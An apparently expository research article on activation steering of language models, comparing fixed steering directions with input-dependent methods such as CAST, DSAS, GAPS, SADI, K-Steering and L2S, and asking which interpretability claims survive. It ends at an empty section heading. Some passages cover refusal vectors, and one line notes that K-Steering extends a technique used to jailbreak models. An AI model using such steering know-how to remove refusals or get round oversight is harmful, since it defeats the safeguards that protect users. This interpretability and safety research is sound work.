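# Input-dependent steering of language models: which interpretability claims for fixed directions still hold

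## Fixed steering directions and what is claimed for them

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its trained weights. In the simplest version, an engineer computes one vector in advance for a concept such as refusal or flattery, then adds it to the model's internal state on every input. Fixed vectors take little compute and seem easy to interpret, because each one appears to represent a single concept that can be examined. Newer methods compute a new edit for each input. Researchers disagree about how much interpretability is lost as a result, which depends on how interpretable fixed vectors were in the first place.

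### The edit and where its direction comes from

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer in turn uses the current vectors to compute an update for every token position, then adds it to the vector there. This running sum is called the *residual stream*, and its value at one layer and one token position is an *activation*, written h. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token, and the scores into probabilities.

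Steering interrupts this process at a chosen layer and replaces h with

h′ = h + αd

where d is the steering direction and α, the coefficient, sets how strongly to apply it. The later layers carry on from h′ as though the model had computed it unaided. An early version, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), took d from a single pair of prompts with opposed meanings, such as love and hate, by subtracting one activation from the other.

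A single pair gives a noisy direction, so later work averages over many pairs. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) wrote each multiple-choice question twice, once ending in the answer letter that shows a behaviour and once in the letter that shows its opposite. They recorded the activation at the answer letter, subtracted within each pair and averaged the results. This gives a *difference of means*, the mean activation with the behaviour minus the mean without it. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or change) with α = 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83. Subtracting the vector lowered the probability to 0.45.

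The other common method trains a *probe*, a simple classifier that detects a concept from activations. The probe is usually a logistic regression, which finds a flat boundary between activations with the concept and activations without it. The direction d is the vector perpendicular to that boundary. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes both this method and the difference of means.

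A toy case with two-number activations shows why the two recipes can disagree. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates the geometry with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature; the numbers below are invented. Suppose mentioning a cat adds (1, 1) to the activation and a happy tone adds (0, 2).

| Text | Activation h | Reading along (1, 1) | Reading along (1, 0) |
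|---|---|---|---|
| no cat, neutral | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| no cat, happy | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| cat, neutral | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| cat, happy | (1, 3) | 4 | 1 |

The cat activations average (1, 2) and the others (0, 1), so the difference of means is (1, 1), which is exactly the shift that a cat produces. An unconstrained probe learns (1, 0), because the first number alone separates the two groups perfectly. Reading along (1, 1) gives 2 both for happy text with no cat and for neutral text with one, so it cannot tell them apart. Adding (1, 0) to the happy, catless activation (0, 2) gives (1, 2), which is a cat plus only half of the original happy tone.

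*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls a probe a *filter*, the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, and a difference of means a *pattern*, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, results improved steadily as the chosen direction moved from filter towards pattern.

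A probe's direction also depends on how heavily its training penalises large weights. In the toy case, a heavy penalty turns the probe towards (1, 1), and with no penalty it ends at (1, 0). *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) left logistic regression out of its main experiments for this reason. Training accuracy stayed between 0.980 and 1.000 at every penalty tried, so it could not be used to choose between the resulting directions.

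The choice between the two methods matters more for some concepts than for others. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For compassion, the average was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 and 0.80, and the two groups of activations overlapped most in the case with the lowest figure. The toy pair scores 0.71. When the methods give different directions, there is some evidence for using the difference of means to intervene. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of true and false statements, it classified about as accurately as logistic regression and had more causal influence on the model's outputs.

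### The linear representation hypothesis

Adding one vector to thousands of different activations can have a coherent effect. The usual explanation is the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates a weak version, in which some or many of the features a model uses are directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all of them are. A feature here is roughly any property or intermediate quantity that the model keeps track of. Smith thinks there is considerable evidence for the weak version but regards the strong version as much more speculative.

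*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several counterexamples to the strong version, including days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version cannot be falsified, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the "some" features it covers. Results also depend on how the feature is defined. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, probes for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99 per cent.

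Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim must name the model, layer, feature and data. It must also be about either *formation* (a linear probe can recover the feature) or *use* (later computation relies on the feature). Much of the steering literature assumes the hypothesis without specifying it in this way.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the most exact version of the hypothesis. It defines a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as king and queen, or man and woman, for gender. Two concepts are *causally separable* if each can vary without the other. Gender and English-or-French are causally separable because all four combinations exist (king, queen, roi, reine). English-or-French and English-or-Russian are not, because a word cannot be both French and Russian.

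Park and colleagues study the model's last step, where each candidate word has its own vector and its score is the dot product of that vector with the final activation. They prove that if the word-vector differences for a concept all point the same way, this shared direction works as a probe. For a given pair of words, the log-odds of one over the other rise in proportion to the activation's dot product with that direction. They also prove that if the concept has a direction among the activations, steering by adding more of that direction raises the odds of the target concept without changing the odds of any causally separable concept.

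The reading direction and the steering direction lie in different spaces, and training does not determine how to compare them. Multiplying all the word vectors by an invertible matrix and applying the compensating transformation to the activations changes the angles but leaves every probability the same, so an ordinary cosine has no guaranteed meaning. Park and colleagues instead measure angles with a *causal inner product*, chosen so that causally separable concepts are perpendicular. Under this inner product, the reading and steering directions coincide. They also coincide in the toy case, where "cat" and "happy" each get their own axis and both recipes return (1, 0).

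To estimate this inner product, Park and colleagues assume that knowing whether a randomly chosen vocabulary word is French gives little information about whether it is male or female. This assumption leads to a formula based on the covariance of the word vectors. A family of inner products fits the theory, and they pick the simplest. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, they found a shared direction for 26 of 27 concepts, all except the relation of a thing to its part. After "Long live the", increasing the coefficient on the male-to-female direction from 0 to 0.4 made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

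The result covers less than people often cite it for. It concerns the last layer, and most steering happens in the middle ones. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, object that no pair of single words defines truthfulness, and that king and queen differ in their first letter as well as in gender. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the perpendicularity found in this line of work appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, point out that n dimensions hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions. A model with more concepts than dimensions therefore has to let some of them overlap, and steering along one then disturbs others.

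### Five claims

People who use fixed directions tend to run several different promises together.

| Claim | What in the hypothesis supports it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: projecting an activation on d tells whether the concept is present | Features are linearly readable | The projection fails to separate presence from absence, or stops doing so in new contexts |
| Sameness: d pushes the output towards the same concept in every context | Each concept has a single global direction | On some inputs the same vector pushes away from the concept or towards another one |
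| Strength: a larger α gives more of the concept, in order | Position along the direction encodes amount | The effect stalls or reverses as α grows |
| Mechanism: the edit works by changing the quantity the model itself uses | Later computation uses the direction | The model ignores the direction, or the edit reaches the output by another route |
| Inspect-once: one examination of d covers all inputs | A direction's meaning is the same everywhere | An input outside the examined set on which d has an effect the examination gave no reason to expect |

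An example from Panickssery and colleagues suggests that a steering vector can also detect a behavior. The phrase "I cannot help" scores positive along their refusal vector, while words about hacking into a friend's account score negative. This is a weak test because it covers only a couple of sample answers. There is also a theoretical reason for caution, because features can add up linearly in an activation without being linearly readable from it. For m possible features with at most k present at once, Garg and colleagues note that a non-linear decoder can recover them all from on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions. They prove that linear probes need far more, at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k).

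The sameness claim, that one direction works in all contexts, goes beyond what most early evidence could show. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) observe that a vector that works on inputs like those it came from demonstrates only local linearity. They attribute this property to all continuous functions, though it actually holds for differentiable ones. Either condition is weak, so local linearity is little evidence for a claim about the whole space. They tested 40 datasets and two chat models, and on several datasets the vector moved nearly half of the inputs the wrong way, so the sameness claim is false for those vectors. It is harder to tell whether this is because of how the vectors were made or because some concepts have no single direction. Measurements of how effective directions shift between contexts are relevant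 to that question.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, treats the idea that magnitude encodes a feature's strength as a separate part of the linear representation hypothesis, and the strength claim depends on that part. Panickssery and colleagues claim "precise control" through the coefficient. Most of their results fit this claim, but sycophancy in the 13-billion-parameter model does not, since the probability of the sycophantic answer rose from 0.56 at α = −1 to 0.63 at 0, then fell to 0.60 at +1. They also found that large coefficients degrade the text, so they used a limited range. Tan and colleagues summarise each vector by the slope of a straight line fitted over seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. That slope can be positive even if the effect falls at the highest coefficients, so the individual points are also needed to check whether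 the behaviour increases consistently with the coefficient.

Probes give the weakest support to claims about mechanism. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses the term "dead weight" for directions that a probe weights heavily but that have almost no causal effect. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) removes, one at a time, directions that predict when a model will give way under pressure. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710, both clearly better than chance, made no difference to behaviour, while removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced how often the model gave way by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold, but they show that an activation can contain information that the model doesn't use. Conversely, an edit may produce honest-sounding text without acting on whatever the model uses to track honesty.

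The inspect-once claim, that a fixed direction needs to be examined only once, matters most for oversight and has the least support. The numbers in a fixed d don't change, but their effect depends on h and on all the layers above. Smith doubts that a feature's meaning is fixed across the whole network and suggests, following Wittgenstein, that its meaning is its use there. In one small model, Smith found features that carried grammatical number in the circuit under study but seemed to have narrower roles when judged by the texts that activated them most. Different vectors can also produce the same behaviour, which limits what examining any one of them can establish.

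A direction can satisfy some of these claims and fail others. In the toy case, (1, 1) changes only the amount of "cat", on every input and in proportion to α, but it detects "cat" poorly. The probe direction (1, 0) detects "cat" perfectly, but adding it changes other things too. The capitulation direction at 0.632 supports the detection claim but not the mechanism claim. Inspect-once is the least independent of the five claims, because it cannot hold where sameness fails. Sameness does not guarantee it, however, because a vector might push towards honesty on every input and still switch the answer into another language on a few.

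Yao, Li and Liu (2026) reach a similar view mathematically in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Probes and steering vectors are both stored as arrays of the same length but transform differently under a change of coordinates, and converting one into the other requires choosing an inner product. Evidence about a probe is therefore not automatically evidence about a steering vector. The paper's example is a well-known study of refusal that added an array at its full magnitude in one experiment, used only its orientation in another, and counted both as support for a single refusal direction.

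### Two tools for testing them

The first tool is the *Jacobian*, J(h), the matrix that gives, to first order, how a small change in the activation h changes the output scores. A small edit αd changes the scores by about αJ(h)d. Because the Jacobian can vary with h, the same edit can raise a score at one activation and lower it at another. For example, suppose a score is the product of the activation's two numbers. Adding 0.1 × (1, 0) to the activation (1, 3) raises the score from 3 to 3.3, but adding it to (1, −3) lowers the score from −3 to −3.3.

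At the model's last step, each score is a dot product, so the Jacobian J is the same for every input, which is why Park and colleagues' theorems work there. When the edit is made at an earlier layer, non-linear layers stand between it and the output, so J varies with the text. Whether a small edit along a fixed direction d has a consistent effect then depends on whether J(h)d keeps favouring the same concept as the hidden state h changes. For large edits, this first-order estimate can be badly off.

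*Activation patching* is the second tool, and it involves no approximation. Run the model on a source text, "She is the monarch of England", and on a base text that has "He" instead. Copy an activation from the first run into the second and see how the continuation changes. One can also copy a single component. For a direction u of length 1, the patched activation is

h_base + (u·h_source − u·h_base)u

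which gives the base run the source's reading along u and leaves the rest alone. Lee and colleagues give the general formula, for a method that first learns which subspace to swap. *Whole-state patching* copies the entire activation and learns nothing, so it has no trained part that could find a shortcut. It shows that the information is somewhere in h but not where. In either form the patch uses values that the model computed on real text, whereas αd with a large α can push an activation to a place where no text would put it. Patching bears most directly on the mechanism claim.

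Both tools work on any edit, fixed or not, but each of the five claims is about one vector, d. Newer methods replace αd with the output of a function g, so that h becomes h + g(h), and each sentence may get its own vector. There may then be no single direction to project on, coefficient to increase or object to examine. Which of the five claims still have a definite meaning if d becomes a function of the input?

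## How an intervention can depend on the input

Interventions differ in how much of g stays the same across inputs. A fixed direction is the special case g(h) = αd, where α and d are both constant. Some methods keep d and vary α, and others keep a list of vectors and vary the mixture. A third group keeps only a rule for computing a new vector for each input. An engineer can examine more of g before deployment when more of it stays constant.

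*MetaSteer* (2026) sorts steering methods by the geometry they assume, where they intervene and how they compute the edit. It also gives the usual reason for making steering depend on the input, which is that no global vector suits every context if a concept's representation varies with the input.

A constant edit can have different effects on different inputs. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, give an exact formula for one case. They add a fixed vector r to the *queries* of an attention head, the vectors that the head compares with each token's *key* to decide how much attention the token gets. The score for token j changes by λ(r·k_j)/√n, where λ is the coefficient, k_j is the token's key and n is the number of dimensions in the head. Because keys depend on the text, the same r shifts attention differently in each text. When g depends on the input, the edit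 itself varies too.

### Keeping the direction and varying its length

The smallest departure from a fixed vector is a switch. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced CAST, which adds a vector on some prompts and does nothing on others. It uses a *behaviour vector* d, which is an ordinary steering direction, and a *condition vector* c, which detects the prompts that should trigger it. The edit is

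g(h) = α f(sim(h, proj_c h)) d

Here proj_c h is the projection of h onto c, sim is cosine similarity, and f returns 1 on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 on the other. Since the projection is (c·h / c·c)c, the similarity simplifies to |c·h| / (‖c‖‖h‖), the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. The gate therefore gives the same output for an activation pointing directly away from c as for one pointing along it. This doesn't matter if c·h has the same sign for all real activations, but anyone inspecting the gate should check that it does.

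A grid search selects the layer for the comparison, the threshold, and which side of the threshold opens the gate. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) used CAST's official code, searched the first 15 layers, and ran the check only while the model processed the prompt. Once the gate opens, CAST adds d at every later token. With a prompt-only check, a response that turns harmful halfway through cannot open the gate until the next prompt. Other papers define the gate as a function of the current token's activation, so two papers reporting results for "CAST" may be testing different functions.

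*PatchBench* (2026) gave CAST and an ungated method the same refusal vector and the same coefficient. On a prompt that opens the gate, both methods make the same edit, so whatever an engineer has learned about d still applies. The gate avoids the flaws of d only on inputs it excludes. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* warns that an imperfect refusal vector can produce inconsistent refusals even when the condition fires correctly.

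DSAS replaces the switch with a dial. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, blend the original activation with the steered one, in proportions set by a probe. When the steering consists of adding αd, the blend reduces to

g(h) = p(h)αd, with p(h) = σ(θ·h + b)

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and θ and b are the probe's weights and offset. To train the probe, they collect a *source set* of texts that show the unwanted behaviour and a *control set* of neutral texts. At each layer they average the activations over all the tokens of a text, because nobody has labelled which tokens make it toxic. They then compress the averages to fewer dimensions, to limit overfitting, and fit a logistic regression that separates the two sets. When the model runs, they apply the probe to single tokens,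 although it has seen only averages in training.

DSAS gives one readable number per token and layer, which measures how closely an activation resembles the source set. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues say that DSAS improves interpretability because it pinpoints which tokens require steering and by how much, but the number does not directly measure whether steering is needed. It also comes from θ, while the edit runs along d. These two vectors need not align, so an engineer has both to inspect at each layer.

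Conditional steering depends on the control texts as much as on either vector. Training the probe and the steering together, with no penalty for disturbing control texts, pushed the learned strengths close to 1 for every activation, which is ordinary unconditional steering. DSAS can also scale edits that are not fixed vectors, such as a map that rescales each dimension of h. Then p(h) sets how far the activation moves, but the direction also varies with h.

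Other methods, including CLAS and MERA, also keep the direction fixed and vary the coefficient. MERA sets the coefficient in proportion to the activation's distance from a probe's boundary.

### Keeping parts of a vector, or a list of vectors

A gate can also act on each dimension separately. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, argue that adding a whole vector is wasteful, since many dimensions carry no information about the concept and others already have acceptable values. Their edit is

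g(h) = α q(h) (m ⊙ n(h)) ⊙ d

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, q(h) is a gate from CAST or DSAS, and m and n(h) are lists of zeros and ones.

The mask m is fixed. It selects dimensions using the estimated probability that a random source example has a higher value than a random example of the wanted behaviour. A probability of 0.5 means the dimension carries no information, so m keeps a dimension only if the estimate is more than seven standard deviations from 0.5. With 700 examples of each kind, that means below about 0.39 or above about 0.61. The mask n(h) changes at every token. It uses bell curves fitted to each dimension's values in each set of examples, and switches a dimension on only when its current value is more likely under the source curve than under the other curve.

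Gemma-3 4B, a small open model, produced toxic text in 6.52 per cent of continuations. With a fixed limit on lost capability, DSAS reduced this to 3.52 per cent, and DSAS with both masks reduced it to 0.48 per cent. Fereidouni and colleagues credit most of the gain to the changing mask. Their results with CAST on the same model are more mixed. The constant mask alone reduced toxicity from 3.70 to 2.78 per cent, slightly more than the changing mask alone, which reduced it to 3.06 per cent. When the task was to remove a concept such as "football" from the text, the changing mask produced nearly all the improvement and the constant mask made the results slightly worse.

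The masked vector is never more than 90 degrees from d, because every surviving entry keeps its sign, but the angle can still be large. If the surviving entries hold a quarter of d's squared length, the cosine is 0.5 and the angle is 60 degrees. Masking can also change what the vector means. In the earlier toy case, masking the second entry of the cat vector (1, 1) leaves (1, 0), which also dampens the happy tone. Nobody could inspect every masked vector, since 1,000 retained dimensions allow 2^1000 masks.

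An edit is easier to read when it is a weighted sum of whole vectors, g(h) = w₁v₁ + … + w_kv_k, where each v_i stands for a named concept and w_i is its weight. For reasoning tasks, *Steer2Adapt* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses five vectors, one for each of the Big Five personality traits. It searches for weights using a few examples of the task and an objective that rewards correcting wrong answers and penalises spoiling right ones more heavily. The weights then stay the same for every input of that task, although the phrase "dynamically composing" appears in the paper's subtitle. Steer2Adapt therefore produces one fixed direction per task, and all five claims apply to it as to any other fixed direction.

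Han and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.2 per cent over nine tasks and three models, and call the method transparent. An engineer can see how much of each trait went into the sum, but the trait names explain less than they appear to. On code generation, for example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score rose from 59.11 to 72.25, and it is not obvious why a mixture of traits such as openness and extraversion should help a model write code.

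*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes MAT-STEER, which chooses weights from the input by learning a gate for each attribute and setting the intensity of several vectors at every token. *FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues) also uses a gate, followed by a stage that assembles a vector. A scheme like MAT-STEER's has a fixed set of vectors but can mix them in continuously varying proportions. Examining each vector separately does not show how a mixture behaves, and Oozeer and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding vectors for several attributes at once mostly failed.

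SADI stores no direction at all. Wang, Yang and Peng (2025), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, compute the usual mean difference D between positive and negative examples, then use it only to decide where to intervene. A mask M has a 1 at the K entries with the largest differences and a 0 elsewhere, and

g(h) = δ(M ⊙ h)

The method multiplies the chosen entries by 1 + δ, so a positive δ makes them larger in magnitude without changing their sign. With δ = 0.5, an entry of 3 rises to 4.5 and an entry of −3 falls to −4.5. If positive values express the concept, the edit pushes the input with the negative entry further from it. For any activation h, the opposite activation −h gets the opposite edit, so the sameness claim doesn't apply because the method doesn't add a single vector to every input.

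Wang and colleagues tested this design against a version that keeps the mask but adds the stored difference, δ(D ⊙ M). Both versions edited the outputs of attention heads in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model.

| Task | Unsteered | Fixed vector, chosen heads | Scaling, random heads | Scaling, chosen heads (SADI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 70.80 | 71.20 | 72.40 | 78.80 |
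| StoryCloze (story endings) | 65.06 | 69.42 | 71.87 | 79.75 |

The SADI paper attributes the fixed vector's lower scores to a mismatch between its direction and the meaning of the input. The random control suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Scaling randomly chosen heads beat the fixed vector on all five tasks in the comparison, so amplifying the model's own activations seems to help somewhat even in the wrong heads. D and h can also differ greatly in size, so the same δ may not produce edits of comparable length. The version of SADI that edits hidden states, the closest to ordinary steering, scored only 55.99 on StoryCloze, worse than no steering.

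### Taking the direction from the slope of a scorer

Li, Li and Huang (2026), in *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, trace the failures of fixed vectors to the assumption behind the sameness claim. They train a differentiable function s(h) that scores how strongly an activation expresses the concept. The direction at each activation is the local gradient ∇s(h), along which the score rises fastest. In the simplest form,

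g(h) = α∇s(h)

This looks like a complete break with fixed directions, but how much the direction varies depends on the kind of function chosen for s.

A linear scorer, s(h) = w·h + b, has gradient w at every activation, so the method produces a fixed direction.

A logistic scorer, s(h) = σ(w·h + b), has the gradient s(1 − s)w, so the direction is always w and only the length depends on the input. The gradient is 0.25w where the score is 0.5, and about 0.01w where the score is 0.99 or 0.01. An activation that scores near 0 for the concept therefore gets almost no push, though it may need the largest one. The gradient of log s is (1 − s)w, which is largest where the concept is absent. Rescaling every gradient to the same length removes this variation and leaves a fixed vector.

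The direction starts to vary once the scorer has a hidden layer. Suppose the layer has m ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise:

s(h) = a₁ max(0, w₁·h + b₁) + … + a_m max(0, w_m·h + b_m)

A unit contributes a_jw_j to the gradient when it is active and nothing when it is not. The gradient is the sum over the active units, and it stays constant until h crosses a boundary where some unit switches. With two units, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), with a₁ = a₂ = 1 and no offsets, the complete list is:

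- (1, 1) where both numbers in h are positive
- (1, 0) where only the first is
- (0, 1) where only the second is
- (0, 0), no edit, where neither is

A ReLU scorer is therefore a finite set of fixed directions with a rule for choosing among them. An engineer could in principle inspect every direction, but m units allow up to 2^m patterns, which is 1,024 for ten units and about 10^77 for 256. Scorers with smooth non-linear units have no finite list of directions, since their gradients can change continuously.

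K-Steering, proposed by Oozeer and colleagues, is a case of this kind. It uses a classifier with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and one output for each style of writing. The steering loss L is the average output for the unwanted styles minus the average for the wanted ones, and h′ = h − α∇L. Because L uses the raw outputs, before softmax turns them into probabilities, the gradient is constant within each activation pattern. The two layers allow up to 2^512 patterns, but every resulting direction is a combination of the 256 weight vectors in the first layer, so all the directions lie in a subspace of at most 256 dimensions. An engineer can therefore state in advance which directions the method can never use, and record which patterns occur on a test set.

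One version takes several shrinking steps and recomputes the gradient after each. The activation may cross a boundary on the way, in which case the total edit adds up several of the listed directions. Another version removes a style by reflection,

h′ = h − 2((h·v)/(v·v))v

where v is the gradient of the unwanted output. This reverses the part of h that lies along v, and so the edit depends on h even where v is constant.

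Oozeer and colleagues tested single-step K-Steering on three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, with six conversational tones and ten debating styles. It beat contrastive activation addition, the difference-of-means method described earlier, in every condition, and beat a second baseline in all but one, where the two tied. The main score came from a second classifier of the same design, trained on final-layer activations. Oozeer and colleagues also used a language model to judge the texts in the 15 cases with the largest differences, and its judgments matched the classifier's in 10. The evidence that K-Steering moves activations is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changes the writing.

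With every method in this family, the scorer learns what separates two groups, as a probe does, so following its gradient can change more than the concept. The probe direction did the same in the cat example. A more flexible scorer gives the intervention more ways to raise the score without producing the concept. K-Steering extends a technique that earlier researchers used to jailbreak models.

The scorer in *ODESteer* (Zhao et al., 2026) is the logarithm of the ratio between an activation's probability density among positive examples and its density among negative ones. The method follows the scorer's gradient in several steps. It still reduces to a fixed direction if both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, because the log ratio is then linear in h.

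### Predicting a vector for each prompt

A network can also produce the vector directly. *Learning to Steer* (Parekh, Khayatan et al., 2025) applies a version called L2S to models that process both images and text. The motivation is that what counts as a "safe" answer depends on the request. A question about hacking calls for a refusal, while one about investments calls for a suggestion to consult an adviser.

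Training takes four steps:

1. For each training input X, write one completion that shows the desired behaviour and one that shows the undesired behaviour.
2. Run the model on both and subtract the activations at a chosen layer, which gives a vector z_X for that input alone.
3. Run the model on X without either completion and record the activation c_X at the last token of the query.
4. Train a small network g to predict z_X from c_X, mainly by minimising the squared error ‖z_X − g(c_X)‖².

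At run time, the network processes the query once and doesn't need written completions. L2S then adds the vector αg(c_X) to the activation at every token of the response, so the vector varies between queries but not within a response.

The network has 100 hidden units, each with an output between −1 and 1, followed by a linear layer. Every vector it predicts is therefore a weighted sum of at most 100 stored vectors in a 4,096-dimensional space, plus a constant offset if the linear layer has one. An engineer can inspect those 100 vectors in advance, but not the weighted sums that future queries will produce. Training takes between ten seconds and a minute on one graphics card.

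Parekh and colleagues tested L2S on LLaVA-v1.5 with 1,531 image-and-text queries in twelve categories, holding out a fifth of the queries for testing. The desired response was a refusal in nine categories and a referral to an expert in the other three (legal, financial and health questions). "Unsafe" below is the share of responses that a safety classifier marked as harmful, averaged over thresholds of 0.5 and above. Quality is a language model's rating from 0 to 9.

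| Method | Unsafe | Refers to an expert | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.276 | 0.250 | 6.92 |
| Random direction | 0.183 | 0.224 | 6.36 |
| Mean of all the vectors z_X | 0.161 | 0.329 | 6.61 |
| Mean vector from refusal prompts only | 0.089 | 0.276 | 6.42 |
| L2S | 0.082 | 0.395 | 6.56 |
| The true z_X for each query | 0.094 | 0.382 | 6.49 |

A fixed refusal vector does about as well as L2S on harmfulness alone, with no statistically significant difference (p = 0.75). L2S is better because it also handles the questions that need a referral. A switch among three fixed vectors might achieve much the same without a new direction for every query, because the vectors z_X were very similar within each type of behaviour and dissimilar between types. The comparison did not include such a switch. There was some finer variation, since the vectors clustered by topic even when every query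 had the same pair of completions.

In the second experiment, the model had to say whether an object was present in a picture. Mean steering slightly reduced accuracy on all three test sets, while L2S raised it, from 0.841 to 0.877 on the easiest and from 0.770 to 0.792 on the hardest. Parekh and colleagues attribute mean steering's failure to the variety of objects. Another, simpler cause is that the desired completion begins with "Yes" when the object is present and "No" when it is absent. The difference between the desired and undesired answers therefore reverses between these cases and largely cancels in a balanced average.

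To predict z_X, the L2S network has to predict which answer is correct. It may therefore work as a small classifier that reads the answer from the model's activations and writes it back in a form that the later layers use. L2S would still improve accuracy, but not by making the model more truthful.

### Two prompts through three methods

A made-up three-dimensional example shows how these designs differ. Let "How do I hack into a bank account?" have the activation (2, 1, 2) and "How should I invest my savings?" have the activation (1, 2, 2). Suppose adding to the second number makes the model recommend an expert, and adding to the third makes it refuse. The fixed direction is d = (0, 0, 1), with α = 2.

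The gate uses the condition vector (1, 0, 0) and a threshold of 0.5. Both activations have length 3, so the similarities are 2/3 and 1/3, and only the hacking prompt opens the gate. The variable coefficient uses a probe with θ = (2, 0, 0) and b = −3, which gives σ(1) = 0.73 and σ(−1) = 0.27. The predicted vector comes from a network with one hidden unit, where h₁ and h₂ are the first two numbers of the activation:

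g(h) = (0, 1, 1) + tanh(h₁ − h₂) × (0, −1, 1)

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and here gives 0.76 for hacking and −0.76 for investing.

| Prompt | Edit from the gate | Edit from the variable coefficient | Predicted edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 1.46) | (0, 0.24, 1.76) |
| Investing | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.54) | (0, 1.76, 0.24) |

The gate does not steer the model on the investment question, and the variable coefficient steers it slightly towards refusal. Only the predicted vector steers it towards recommending an expert, and the vector's two edits are about 75 degrees apart.

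A third prompt has the activation (2, 2, 1). The gate and the variable coefficient give it the same edits as the hacking prompt. The network gives it (0, 1, 1), a direction it gave neither earlier prompt. We can still tell from the formula that every output lies between (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). With 100 hidden units, a bound of this kind is still available, but it narrows down any particular edit much less.

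### Which claims still have a definite meaning

A claim is well defined, whether or not it is true, if one can say what observation would refute it. Claims about the direction d still apply to any method that keeps d, although a different component often does the detection. CAST detects with c, DSAS with θ, and a gradient method with s(h).

When the direction changes with the input, the sameness claim becomes the claim that every output of g pushes towards the same concept. Examining a single vector cannot settle this, because the claim covers a range of inputs. The strength claim still holds for one input at a time, since an engineer can scale g(h) up and down. The mechanism claim also still holds, because it concerns a particular edit to a particular activation. Inspect-once becomes impractical when there are more possible edits than anyone can examine, as with GAPS, K-Steering and larger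 trained functions such as HyperSteer, the adapters LoRA and ReFT, and FLAS, which Jin, Deng and colleagues present in *Beyond Steering Vector*.

| Method | What is constant | What an engineer can list before deployment | Claims that are still well defined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | Direction and coefficient | One vector | All five |
| CAST | Direction, coefficient and gate | Two vectors and a threshold | All five, for prompts that open the gate |
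| DSAS on a fixed vector | Direction | The direction and the probe at each layer | All five, with p(h)α as the coefficient |
| GAPS | Sign and maximum size of each entry | The full vector and the constant mask, but not every combined mask | All five for the full vector; strength and mechanism for a masked one |
| Steer2Adapt | Direction within a task | The named vectors and their weights | All five, separately for each task |
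| Weights chosen at each token (MAT-STEER) | The list of vectors | The vectors, but not the mixtures | All five for each vector alone; strength and mechanism for a mixture |
| SADI | The mask and δ | The K positions | Strength and mechanism, for each input |
| Gradient of a linear or logistic scorer | Direction | One vector | All five |
| Gradient of a ReLU scorer (K-Steering) | The scorer | Its weights, and the directions only if it has few units | All five, separately for each pattern of active units |
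| Gradient of a smooth non-linear scorer | The scorer | Its weights | Strength and mechanism, for each activation |
| L2S | The network | Up to 100 stored vectors, but not the mixtures | Strength and mechanism, for each prompt |

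## What can be proved about vectors and learned maps

The mechanism claim is that an edit works by changing the quantity the model itself uses. The usual evidence for it is behavioural. An engineer adds a vector, sees the text change as intended, and concludes that the vector represents the concept. Two mathematical results limit that inference. Different steering vectors can have the same effect on the output, and with a sufficiently flexible learned map, one can find any algorithm in any network.

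### Different vectors with the same effect

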